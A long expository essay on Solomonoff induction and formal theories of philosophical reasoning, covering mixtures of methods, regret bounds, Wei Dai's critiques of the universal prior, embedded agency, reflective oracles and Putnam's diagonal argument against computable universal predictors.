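For example, in the bag of coins from the first section, one coin in ten has two heads. Someone draws a coin and tosses it twice. Each toss has a 55% chance of landing heads. If the tosses were independent, the chance of two heads would be 30.25%, but it is 32.5%, because a head on the first toss makes the two-headed coin more likely. For someone who knows which coin was drawn, the first toss carries no further information about the second, so H is the identity of the coin. In one of Ruthenis's examples, the variables are the fragments of a spinning gear, and H covers the gear's speed and material. Given H, the fragments differ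 only in details such as small defects.

A program can list ontologies of this kind, though again some of them stall. Each one also determines an ordinary probability for the low-level data, found by multiplying the probability of each possible H by the probability of the data given that H and adding up the results. Every computable ontology therefore corresponds to a hypothesis already in Solomonoff's mixture, and the weights keep their usual meaning.

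That makes ontologies the tidiest candidate mathematically, but it also means they add little to the original theory. Solomonoff's mixture already includes hypotheses that make the same predictions without using any recognizable concepts, and log loss can't distinguish these from hypotheses that do use them. A sum over all ontologies would also leave out the search for them. Ruthenis suspects that people propose ontologies semi-randomly and discard the failures, using unknown heuristics to narrow the options. The essay's goal is to formalize this process.

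Ruthenis leaves open how to choose the low-level variables, for example how to know to draw the boundary around the gear, and suggests looking for any set that has a non-trivial H. In the dispute over free will, this choice may be most of the problem, because the two sides disagree about which facts an account has to cover. Ruthenis also takes disagreement about H, as in psychology, as a sign that no proposed H is correct. That seems too strong, because geologists argued about continental drift for half a century even though it was real.

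### Whole methods of reasoning

Rathmanner and Hutter compare Solomonoff induction with prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning in which a forecaster receives predictions from many "experts", which may be people or programs, and uses their past performance to make its own prediction. In Solomonoff induction the experts are all the computable environments, so in any computable environment at least one expert does well.

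In philosophy, an expert could be a program that reads the discussion so far, including any answers already settled, and gives a probability to each possible answer to the next question. One program might imitate a careful utilitarian, another favour whichever side made the last unanswered objection, and a third give every answer the same probability. A program can list all such programs, but only if the list also includes some that never finish.

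A method isn't true or false, so its weight can't be the probability that it is true. The weight is more like a head start, which the regret bound expresses in bits.

This pool is broader than the others because a program can apply a definition or an ontology to each question it receives. It can also store notes, so it can have something like the changing hidden state in Dai's sketch of a philosopher. But Dai's philosopher also proposes new ideas and arguments, while these methods only evaluate the ones they receive. The mixture might give a probability of 80% to the claim that moral facts exist without offering a reason that anyone could examine. Such an answer would lack most of what matters to people who want philosophy to provide understanding.

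### A dominance theorem for philosophical methods

Suppose that questions arrive one at a time, each with a finite list of possible answers, and that someone announces the right answer after each round. The mixture updates its weights on each announcement, just as Solomonoff's does on each bit. For any sequence of questions, discussions and answers, and for every method i in the pool with starting weight wᵢ,

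total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of method i + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The proof is the same as before. The questions and arguments can be anything at all, since nobody has to predict them.

With 1,024 equally weighted methods, the regret is at most 10 bits. That averages to at most 0.001 bits per question over 10,000 questions, but up to half a bit per question over 20. Half a bit is a lot, because assigning 50% to each answer of a yes-or-no question loses only one bit per question.

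In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg recommends equal weights for a finite pool because they give the strongest single guarantee against all its members. But favoring one school weakens the guarantee against the others only slightly. With eight schools of philosophy and equal weights, the bound is 3 bits against each. If someone gives half the weight to their own school and splits the rest equally among the other seven, the bound is 1 bit against their own school and 3.8 bits against each rival.

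The mixture might also be acceptable to people who disagree. In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg mentions that each predictor in the pool assigns probability 1 to the mixture's predictions converging to its own. A utilitarian and a Kantian who fully trusted their own methods would therefore both be certain that the mixture would come to agree with them. They can't both be right if their methods keep disagreeing, but both have a reason to accept the mixture as referee. Sterkenburg doesn't pursue this reading, partly because it is harder to make sense of when the pool includes programs that may stall.

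### How much of this philosophy supplies

The theorem compares total losses over many rounds. The famous philosophical questions stay open for centuries, so each provides at most one round. Smaller questions, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a definition has a counterexample, come up more often. But a method could do very well on those and badly on free will, and the theorem covers only the questions that people ask and settle.

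Sequential prediction is an awkward format even for science. Sterkenburg defends it but quotes the statistician A. P. Dawid's warning that data may arrive "en bloc, rather than in a natural order", and grants that much of science aims at general theories rather than forecasts. Philosophers are at least as interested in general conclusions, and they have far fewer separate results to test them on.

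The theorem also assumes a fixed pool of methods, but philosophers keep inventing new ones. Gerhard Schurz faces the same problem because he bases a justification of induction on theorems like this one. Sterkenburg (2019) argued that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that holds for an expanding pool. Schurz's reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to pools that grow less than exponentially over time.

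The regret bound shrinks toward zero only if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. For a large class of loss functions, the bound on average regret per round after n rounds with K methods is roughly √(ln K / n). If K doubles every round, ln K / n stays at about 0.69 and the bound never shrinks. Philosophers invent methods much more slowly than that. A more practical worry is that someone inventing a new method already knows the accepted answers to old questions and can build them in, so a good score on those questions is weak evidence.

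A pool of all programs avoids the problem of growth because it already contains every method that anyone could write as a program. But including every program also makes the mixture impossible to run.

The mixture must also be able to answer in probabilities. Sterkenburg describes a pool of two methods, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. A forecaster who must answer yes or no can be wrong in every round, even though one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. Averaging the two methods avoids this problem because the forecaster can answer 50%. Philosophers usually defend positions without attaching probabilities to them, so anyone scoring past debates would have to guess how confident the participants were.

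Philosophy almost completely lacks a way to score predictions, because the right answer isn't revealed after each round. Without that feedback, the mixture's weights stay at their starting values, which then determine how much each hypothesis counts. Intuitions or later agreement might be used in place of right answers, but low loss would then mean agreement with those substitutes.

The theorem compares the mixture with each method only on the discussion that actually took place, so even with a perfect score, the comparison would leave out a method's effect on which questions people ask. Suppose that following one method would have led people to ask better questions and drop a fruitless debate a century earlier. That benefit does not appear in the method's total loss, because the method received only the questions that people did ask. This is a serious omission, since choosing what to ask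 is a large part of doing philosophy well.

### Reichenbach's vindication and Schurz's meta-induction

The theorem guarantees success only if some method in the pool succeeds, which is the kind of guarantee Reichenbach wanted for induction. He had begun with a stronger claim. According to *Reichenbach's Transcendental Probability* (2013), his 1916 dissertation argued that scientific knowledge requires the assumption that stable probabilities exist. The results of a roulette-like game could in principle fluctuate forever without settling into a pattern, but then nobody could learn anything from statistics. One could similarly argue that philosophy must assume its questions have answers that reasoning can reach, but this would show only that philosophers need the assumption, which might still be false.

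His later argument did not rely on the assumption. Sterkenburg explains it using the straight rule, which estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. The rule will find the long-run frequency if the observed frequency eventually settles down. Otherwise there is no long-run frequency for any method to find, so the rule succeeds if any method does.

The argument fails because a sequence can be predictable even if its frequencies never settle. In the sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the share of 1s keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, yet a very short program predicts every bit. Reichenbach replied that the straight rule, applied to the other method's high success rate, would predict that it would continue. He never made this precise, and Sterkenburg doubts that a single rule can work on both events and methods in the way Reichenbach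 needed.

Schurz separates object-induction, which predicts events from past events, from meta-induction, which weighs methods by their past success. He uses a weighted average of the methods because someone who copied the most successful one so far might always switch to a new leader just before it failed. In one standard version, a method's weight shrinks exponentially as its losses add up. With equal starting weights and log loss, this is exactly Bayesian updating, so Solomonoff's mixture is closely related, but it has an infinite pool of methods and unequal starting weights.

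Schurz's justification has two steps. First, meta-induction provably does nearly as well as the best available method. Second, object-induction has, in our experience, been the most successful method so far. So meta-induction currently favours object-induction. Sterkenburg thinks this argument achieves a lot, but points out that it justifies following object-induction only for now, and only if object-induction's lead is large enough to outweigh all its competitors together. Henderson (2023), however, argues in *Crossing Levels* that meta-induction has not yet solved the problem of induction.

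Only the mathematical step carries over to philosophy. Schurz can point out that science has a better record than horoscopes and soothsayers, but there is no comparable record of which philosophical methods have been right. So a philosopher could accept the dominance theorem and still not know which method currently had the most weight in the mixture.

### If every method in the pool is bad

If every method in the pool does badly, the mixture may too, and the theorem will still hold. But including a method that always answers 50% gives some protection against overconfidence. Suppose every school of philosophy gives 90% to its preferred answer on yes-or-no questions and is right only 40% of the time. Each school then loses about 2 bits per question, while always answering 50% loses 1 bit. If the 50% method has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture loses at most 1,010 bits over a thousand questions,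 compared with about 2,050 for each school.

In a pool of all programs, even a school that is wrong nine times out of ten is very useful, because a short program can reverse its answers and assign 90% probability to the results. That program loses less than half a bit per question on average. On yes-or-no questions, then, the methods in a universal pool can't all be reliably wrong. They can all fail only if no program can find a usable pattern in the right answers. Assuming a program could imitate human reasoning, people would presumably fail in that case too, so someone who relied on the mixture would have missed nothing.

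A pool of existing schools offers no such reassurance, because there may be a much better method that nobody has thought of. A mixture of every opinion people held about games of chance in 1500 would have done nearly as well as the best of those opinions, but it would still have lost money to anyone who knew probability theory.

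## Whether Solomonoff induction could already do philosophy

Dai has argued since 2005 against the view that Solomonoff induction could already do philosophy, which would make a separate theory of philosophical reasoning unnecessary. On this view, if a program could imitate human reasoning, then Solomonoff's mixture already contains programs that imitate every human philosopher, including future ones. Anyone who could run Solomonoff induction could then use it to answer philosophical questions. Dai's argument helps show what a theory of philosophical reasoning would have to contain.

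### An agent that cannot question its prior

Dai claims in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that an agent that maximizes expected utility, updates by Bayes's rule and starts from the universal prior could never realize that this prior is wrong, whereas people invented the prior and then came to suspect that it is wrong or incomplete. Dai concludes that a mind can be highly intelligent and still incapable of philosophy, so human philosophical ability must include something that the theory leaves out.

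The premise about the agent holds because updating only moves weight among hypotheses about the data, and "my prior is a bad one" is not one of them. The premise about people also assumes that the prior is wrong. If the prior is right, people are mistaken to suspect it, and the agent is better off for being unable to. One commenter asked Dai for a reason other than intuition to side with people here.

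Dai makes the same criticism of Bayesian updating. The example in the comments is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor of your behaviour tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that has updated on seeing tails can only lose by paying, so it refuses. Its predictions were not wrong, since the coin did land tails. If refusing is an error, the error is in how the agent uses its predictions, and more data would not reveal it.

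A commenter also raised a worry about the claim that people noticed the problem. People would never discover a philosophical blind spot that concealed itself, so the mistakes they have caught are little evidence about the ones they can't catch. Dai answered that people still seem to have fewer such blind spots than one would expect from evolution, perhaps because a single ability to philosophize overcomes them all. The commenter suggested instead that people have many unrelated heuristics that rarely all fail at once. The difference matters for Dai's project because a compact theory like Solomonoff's might capture a single ability, whereas a collection of unrelated heuristics might have no short description.

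### The aliens' box

The argument that the prior is wrong comes from a story in Dai's *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). An advanced alien civilization contacts Earth and announces that some fundamental laws of physics are uncomputable. The aliens make sealed boxes that solve the halting problem, which means that a box can determine whether any given program will ever stop. Each box can check one program per hour. The aliens hand over a free sample and offer to sell more at a reasonable price, on condition that nobody looks inside.

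Scientists test the sample box in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people are ready to spend their savings on one. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale and declares that the box has been right so far by pure chance. The AI's prior covers only computable universes, so it gives zero weight to the hypothesis that the box solves the halting problem, and no number of correct answers can raise that weight.

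Dai argues that people would eventually believe the aliens, and that a formal theory of induction ought to allow for this. He doesn't claim that the aliens are honest.

### The human in the mixture

Yudkowsky gave the main reply in the discussion under Dai's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). In his view, Solomonoff's mixture only has to do as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe, and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. He argued that a person who reasons about uncomputable boxes is presumably still carrying out a computation. This view treats the hypotheses as methods of prediction, so the regret bound holds whatever the source of the data. Under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a commenter withdrew the claim that a zero weight would leave the agent "screwed forever". The commenter had pictured a prior over programs that define universes,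 but the prior is over programs that generate observations.

Yudkowsky's reply implies that one detail of the story is wrong, because Solomonoff's mixture would not attribute the box's record to chance. Suppose the scientists ask about the first million programs on some standard list. Anyone who knew how many of them halt could work out every answer by running all million in parallel until that many had stopped, since the rest never will. That count takes about 20 bits to write down, so the million answers can be described in about 20 bits plus a short fixed program, and the mixture's total loss on them is at most about the length of that description. Treating each answer as a coin flip would give a loss of a million bits. At one question per hour the test would last 114 years, and for nearly all of that time the mixture would predict the box's answers with great confidence.

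In 2009 Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat the mixture at this kind of prediction, but he wondered about a human who bought the box and used it to think. The guarantee covers only computable predictors, and such a person would no longer be one.

The dispute then moved to whether the mixture would believe that the box is genuine. One commenter under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* argued that it could, provided that the brain is computable and a person can become convinced that the box is genuine. On this argument, the program that imitates this person will gain weight as its predictions succeed, and the mixture will reach the same conclusion. Another commenter replied that predicting what someone will conclude is different from concluding it.

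The second commenter seems right about belief, though the first is right about prediction. Suppose one forecaster thinks the box solves the halting problem, and another thinks it runs each program for an enormous but finite time. If they give the same probability to every answer they ever see, no data can separate them, and their disagreement has no effect on the mixture. The mixture includes only a person's forecasts, not the view of the world behind them. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know the next answer, but it matters a great deal in philosophy, where the two sides of a dispute, such as the one over free will, often expect exactly the same observations.

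In *RE: is induction unformalizable?*, a reply to Dai's story, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2005) argued that to a finite mind, "uncomputable" means no more than "uncomputable with the resources I have", because no evidence that such a mind could understand would tell the two apart. Goertzel concluded that a correct formal theory must give the two possibilities the same probability, based on actual experience. But the universal prior gives zero probability to a true halting oracle (a device that solves the halting problem) and a positive probability to a box that merely exceeds everyone's resources. Dai is therefore right, by Goertzel's own standard, that the prior is faulty.

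Reasoning can also sometimes distinguish cases that testing can't. A commenter under Dai's 2010 post proposed an impostor box that answers "halts" only if a proof below some astronomical length shows that the program halts. Another commenter designed a program to expose it. The program lists every program that such proofs show to halt, then loops forever if it finds itself on the list and halts otherwise. If the proof system is sound, the program can't be on the list, so it halts and the impostor answers incorrectly. Nobody could run this program to the end, but a few lines of reasoning show that it halts. The trick works only for someone who can guess which proof system the impostor uses, so it would not settle whether the aliens' box is genuine.

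### Tarski's theorem and Berry's paradox

Giving the reference machine a halting oracle would widen the class of hypotheses and give the aliens' box a positive weight. But Dai points out that machines with this oracle have a halting problem of their own, which none of them can solve, so a box that solved it would have zero weight. The same problem recurs with each stronger oracle. Dai had earlier hoped to avoid this regress by measuring complexity in the language of set theory. In an alphabet of n symbols, each description of length l would add n^(−l) to the weight of the object it describes. This measure covers far more than programs do, but it gives no weight to a device that can tell whether any given statement of set theory is true.

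The obstacle is the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently rich formal language can define truth for its own sentences, because one could then construct a sentence that is true exactly if it is not true. So whichever language a theorist chooses, a device that recognizes all the truths of that language has no finite description in it. Yet a person would consider such a device extremely unlikely, not impossible.

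One commenter under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* argued that this objection applies to every formal language, so it can't be a reason to prefer one over another, and that a theorist has to stop somewhere. That is a fair defence of Solomonoff's choice against its rivals, but it grants Dai's claim that every choice leaves something out. Another commenter thought a language would be enough if it covered everything the agent cares about. The commenter allowed that existing languages might not, and suggested using them for a prototype and extending them later. People do something similar when they adopt a richer language to talk about the truths of a poorer one. Nobody has shown that they can do so without limit, so Tarski's theorem may apply to them too.

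Dai's other general argument adapts Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words" has only twelve words, yet it seems to define that number. Dai's version starts with any probability distribution P over the whole numbers and defines x as the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3. (3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing more than seven trillion 3s.) Such a number must exist, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The definition of x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a reasonable weight. P isn't universal, because it gives x almost no weight.

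A commenter objected that Dai's phrase defines x but yields a program for finding it only if P is computable, and Solomonoff's mixture is not. This is correct as a defence of the theorems, which do not guarantee weight to numbers that no short program can find. Dai replies that this restriction is what is in dispute. Uncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds and displays x, and a person would surely assign that possibility a probability greater than 1/3^^^3.

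In the 2009 discussion, Abram Demski questioned whether description length alone should fix a probability, and asked whether the argument could rely on dominance instead. Dai then constructed another distribution, P′. For each n, he took the first object to which P gives a probability less than 1/3^^^n and gave it 1/3^n, scaling down the rest of P to make room. When n is 2, P gives the object less than one chance in 7.6 trillion, while P′ gives it one in nine. The ratio of P′ to P on these objects grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′.

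This version avoids the objection about description length, and it is the stronger of the two. It proves that a prior can be universal only relative to some class of distributions, since anyone who can define the prior can use it to define a distribution that it fails to dominate. Likewise, a prior for philosophy might cover every view expressible in some fixed language, but a philosopher could use the prior to define a view that it doesn't cover.

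### Better bets without better predictions

Dai also looked for a contest that a person could win. His first attempt, in the 2009 discussion, used an adversary that can compute the mixture's predictions and always supplies the bit to which the mixture gives the lower probability. The mixture therefore guesses every bit wrong, while the rule "always guess 0" is right whenever the mixture favours 1, so the rule eventually leads by any number of correct guesses. Yudkowsky objected to scoring by the number of correct guesses. Under log loss, the mixture's probabilities would drift towards 50%, and it would lose only a finite amount more than someone who treated the bits as coin tosses.

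Dai conceded this, provided that people have to express their beliefs as computable numbers. But people can also reason with quantities they can't calculate. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n states can print on a blank tape before stopping. It grows faster than any computable function. Suppose someone thinks that a 0 has a probability of 1/BB(100) and that they would win BB(101) by betting on it. They can see that the bet is good without working out either number.

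Dai then built a game on this idea. The data consist of runs of 1s whose lengths are BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, with a 0 after each run. In every round the player bets on 0, which pays 1 if a 0 comes up, or on 1, which always pays 1/2^100. Someone who knows how the sequence works will bet on 1 in all but the first few rounds, because the tiny payments over a long run add up to far more than 1. But after each 0, the mixture gives some probability to another 0 at every place with a simple description, such as after a run twice as long as the last. A player using the mixture bets on 0 wherever that probability exceeds 1/2^100. Once the runs are long enough, every such bet loses, and the player makes infinitely many of them.

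The loss is small, though. Fewer than 2^100 places in each run have descriptions short enough to lead the mixture into this error, so it loses less than 1 per run, and the runs soon become longer than any game people could play. Dai suggested a slower sequence on which the same error would be more frequent. A commenter on the 2010 post objected that the person starts out knowing what the sequence is. Dai answered that the usual guarantee covers every computable rival, even one that starts with the right idea, as long as the world is computable. His game shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to decisions in uncomputable worlds. By then Yudkowsky found it "potentially convincing" that someone who reasoned in logic could make better decisions in such a world, although not better predictions of experience.

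Whether the mixture can do philosophy depends less on the betting game than on what it would do with a philosophical argument. Given a long enough transcript of philosophers' discussions, the mixture could predict that they will call the universal prior wrong, and predict their reasons. It would then continue to use the same prior. People who find the reasons convincing change how they reason, and nothing in Solomonoff's definition corresponds to that step. Someone could learn from reading the predicted discussion, but it would imitate the philosophers in the transcript, with no guarantee of improving on them.

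### Getting answers out of the programs

Dai has raised another difficulty, which remains even if the universe is computable. Suppose someone had the mixture's weights, updated on all of humanity's observations, and wanted to know the probability that the universe has a creator, or that we live in a computer simulation. The weights belong to programs that print the observations, so this person would have to work out which programs describe a creator or a simulation, and then add up the weights of those programs.

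Adding up the weights of programs is easier than deciding which programs describe a simulated world. Suppose program A computes some laws of physics and prints what an observer in that world sees, while program B computes a larger world in which somebody builds a computer and runs A on it. If B is 30 bits longer, A gets about a billion times as much weight, which looks like strong evidence against a simulation. But to reach that conclusion, somebody first had to recognize a builder and a computer in B's computation. A third program might print the same observations by a shortcut that never represents the builder separately, and whether it describes a simulated world depends on what it takes for a computation to contain a person. The physics in A might also lead to civilizations that simulate their ancestors, so that A itself would contain both simulated and unsimulated observers.

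The question about a creator has the same problem. A creator with a humanlike mind may take many more bits to describe than simple physics, unless the creator also arose from simple physics. But nobody has calculated these description lengths, and one would still need to say which programs contain a creator. Solomonoff induction therefore replaces one philosophical question with another, about how to interpret programs, and provides no method for answering it.

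### Predictors inside the world they predict

An agent can't question its own prior unless it can think about itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why this is hard. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to understand and is made of the same material. Since she is smaller than her world, she can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, so she can't start with a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

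Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, which uses Solomonoff induction to predict its environment, resembles Alexei. AIXI is uncomputable, but its hypotheses describe environments that programs can simulate, so none of them can describe a world that contains AIXI. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI controlling this robot would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its own actions and doesn't predict them.

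One could ask the agent to predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Its choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual convergence theorem no longer applies. Even in a world that only repeats each action back to the agent, some sequences of actions would stop the ordinary mixture from ever fully learning the rule. Normalizing the probabilities so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff did, fixes this for deterministic worlds. Wyeth and Hutter add that the agent might never choose a sequence that causes the problem.

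A more thorough remedy is the reflective oracle, which *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses to let agents reason about others as powerful as themselves. The oracle answers questions about whether a given machine will output 1 with a probability above some threshold, and the machine may consult the same oracle. This raises a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be false. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. Here it answers yes half the time, so the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is consistent with answering at random.

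Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that, with an ordinary oracle, the best predictor for a class can belong to that class, but the oracle cannot compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit. A stronger oracle can compute them, but it also enlarges the class, and it cannot compute the probabilities given by the best predictor for the larger class. With a reflective oracle, a predictor can dominate a class that includes itself, and the same oracle can compute its predictions. Kusum also proves that this predictor learns rules that cover only part of the data, even if the rest is uncomputable. If a rule sets upper and lower limits on the probability of the next bit, the expected sum of the squared amounts by which the predictions fall outside those limits is at most about 0.35 times the length of the rule's description, plus a constant. This partly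 solves Emmy's problem, because a useful hypothesis no longer has to describe the whole world.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same construction to agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can expect the copy to choose as it does, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

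These results remove one obstacle to self-examination, since hypotheses can now use the predictor's own forecasts. They don't stop Dai's regress, because machines with a reflective oracle still can't decide which machines of their own kind halt. The predictor would therefore again assign zero weight to a box that could. Being able to forecast its own forecasts also doesn't give a predictor a standard for judging whether its prior is good.

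The new predictors are still far too powerful to build. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and colleagues, 2025) proves that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approach their answers by repeated revision, but there is no general way to tell when it has finished. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with reasoners that have limited time and memory. People do much of their philosophy on paper, whereas AIXI would have no use for a scratchpad or a calculator.

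## Uncomputability and what it means to approximate the ideal

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable, and a cleverer definition would not have changed that. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963, while criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, Putnam required a universal method of prediction to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, since otherwise it would hardly count as a method. He proved that nothing meets both conditions.

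The proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it, one bit at a time:

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far to get its probability that the next bit is a 1.
2. If that probability is above 1/2, make the next bit a 0. Otherwise make it a 1.
3. Add the new bit to the sequence and start again.

Laplace's rule estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. We can construct a sequence that defeats the rule by choosing a 1 whenever this probability is at most 1/2, and a 0 otherwise. The probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is a 1. The probability of another 1 is then 2/3, so the second bit is a 0. This returns the probability to 1/2, so the third bit is a 1. The resulting sequence is 101010…, a pattern that is easy to continue.

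The predictor never gives the bit that occurs a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit in every round. Over a million rounds it does no better than someone who answers 50% every time. Yet the sequence is computable, because the three steps are themselves a program. A rival predictor that runs this program has no loss at all, so the first predictor's regret against it grows without limit. (Some computable probabilities are so close to 1/2 that no program can tell which side they fall on. The builder can then settle for a bit with a probability of at most 0.51, which still costs the predictor 0.97 bits per round.)

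Adding the troublesome sequence to the predictor as a new hypothesis with half the weight would limit its loss on that sequence to at most one bit. But the new predictor would still be computable, so the same three steps would produce another sequence that defeats it. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable. Its regret against each computable predictor is bounded, which would be impossible if a program could carry out the three steps against it.

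In philosophy, the argument implies that no explicit procedure does almost as well as every other explicit procedure on every possible series of questions. A given procedure may still do well on the questions people actually face, because nobody chooses the answers to defeat it.

### Levels of computability

Some uncomputable problems are easier to approximate than others. No program can determine, for every given program, whether it ever stops. But a program can start with the guess "never", run the given program, and change the guess if it stops. The final guess is always right, although someone who sees "never" cannot tell whether it is final. This makes the problem limit-computable.

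| Level | What a program can produce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value, to any accuracy requested | The predictions of Laplace's rule |
| Semi-computable | Estimates that never fall and that converge to the value | The probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to a string |
| Limit-computable | Estimates that may rise or fall but converge to the value | The mixture's probability for the next bit |
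| Higher levels | No estimates that are sure to converge | The standard form of AIXI |

An ordinary Turing machine can approximate only limit-computable things. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the ideal agent AIXI is not limit-computable, but they also found a limit-computable version that comes as close to the best expected reward as one likes.

The mixture's predictions are harder to approximate than its probabilities for strings, because each prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities. Suppose a program has found inputs that put its estimate for the probability of a string x at 0.20 and for x followed by a 1 at 0.10. The predicted probability of a 1 is then 50%. If the program next finds an input with weight 0.05 that prints x followed by a 0, the estimate for x rises to 0.25 and the prediction falls to 40%. Later discoveries may raise the prediction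 again.

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter proved that no other way of calculating the predictions avoids this. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. Suppose a program could approximate the mixture's probability of a 1 with estimates that never fall. We could then compute a sequence by writing 1s until the estimate for another 1 passes 50%, which must happen because the mixture learns the sequence of all 1s. Next we write a 0, then more 1s until the estimate passes 50% again, then another 0, and so on. Because the estimates never fall, the mixture's probability of a 1 is above 50% before each of these 0s. The mixture therefore never converges on this computable sequence, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

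Putnam's argument also applies if we lower the standard and treat limit-computable predictors as usable methods. A universal method would then have to match all of them and be limit-computable itself, and no method can do both. A machine with a halting oracle can compute every limit-computable prediction, so it can carry out the three steps against any limit-computable predictor. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, and so is a rival that predicts it perfectly. The same argument works at each higher level, with a stronger oracle.

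The class of semi-computable semimeasures contains a member that dominates all the others, so it had seemed to make it possible to meet both of Putnam's conditions. But the dominance holds for the probabilities of strings, not for the predictions a forecaster needs. Sterkenburg considers the suggestion that Solomonoff's definition is at least the best compromise between the two conditions, but replies that one could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both.

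### The ideal as a gold standard

Defenders reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. Sterkenburg compares this defence with ideal epistemology, in which philosophers look for standards of rationality that no real thinker could meet but that people can approximate. For example, nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, but finding a contradiction is still a reason to revise at least one of them.

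Solomonoff's definition seems well suited to this role. If we leave out all programs above a certain length and stop the others after a fixed number of steps, the result is computable, and it approaches the original definition as both limits grow. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a work on ideal agents, proposes that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, meaning that computable approximations can converge to it in this way. Solomonoff's predictor meets that requirement. But an ideal can only guide people if they can tell which of two methods comes closer to it.

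### What counts as an approximation

According to Sterkenburg, any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction if one may choose the machine and the limits on computation. For example, a universal machine could start by reading the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, the machine prints bits with the probabilities given by Laplace's rule. If it is 1, the machine idles for a trillion steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. The Solomonoff predictor for this machine has all the usual guarantees. But discarding programs that spend more than a billion steps on a single bit leaves only Laplace's rule, which cannot even learn the sequence 101010….

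Calling a method an approximation means very little until someone names the machine and the limits. Sterkenburg adds that every approximation loses the property that made the mixture seem ideal. However high the limits are, the result is computable, so by Putnam's argument it fails on some computable sequence.

A theorist can answer the first complaint by fixing the machine in advance and measuring how far a method falls short of the mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) measures this gap as the method's expected extra log loss when the data come from the mixture itself. It proves that if the gap is small, the method's extra error is also small on average, weighting each possible source by its prior, although the extra error for a single source can be enormous.

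Their proof uses a method that makes the same predictions as the mixture except after one rare opening string. Suppose the mixture gives that string a probability of one in a million, and after it the method gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next 10,000 bits. Because the string is so unlikely, the gap is at most 0.01 bits, and the average extra error, measured by squared differences, is at most 0.007. But if the source is a fixed sequence that begins with this string, the method's squared errors add up to at least 5,000. In the worst case, the extra error is proportional to the gap divided by the source's weight, so it doubles with every bit added to the source's description.

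Li and Teng also prove that a method with a finite gap over an endless sequence has a finite total error for every computable source. Such a method would learn every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument shows no computable method can do, so no computable method has a finite gap. A computable method can be close to the universal mixture over a thousand or a billion bits, but not over an endless sequence.

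The difference between average and worst-case error matters for philosophy. Philosophical questions are a tiny share of the questions people ask, so a reasoner could approximate an ideal very well on average and still handle them badly. Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare kinds of task a larger share of the training data, and show that the error bound then depends on that share instead of the tasks' original frequency. Doing this for philosophy would require a large supply of good philosophical reasoning and some agreement about which reasoning is good.

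### Neth's dilemma

Approximations can also differ from one another. Sterkenburg cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023, which starts from two common objections to Solomonoff's theory and the usual replies to them:

1. Different reference machines lead to different predictions. The usual reply is that the predictions almost surely converge, because by the invariance theorem description lengths on any two machines differ by at most a fixed amount.
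2. No Solomonoff predictor is computable. The usual reply is that people can use a computable approximation.
3. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may do this for different sequences.
4. Convergence is guaranteed only between predictors that agree on what has probability zero.

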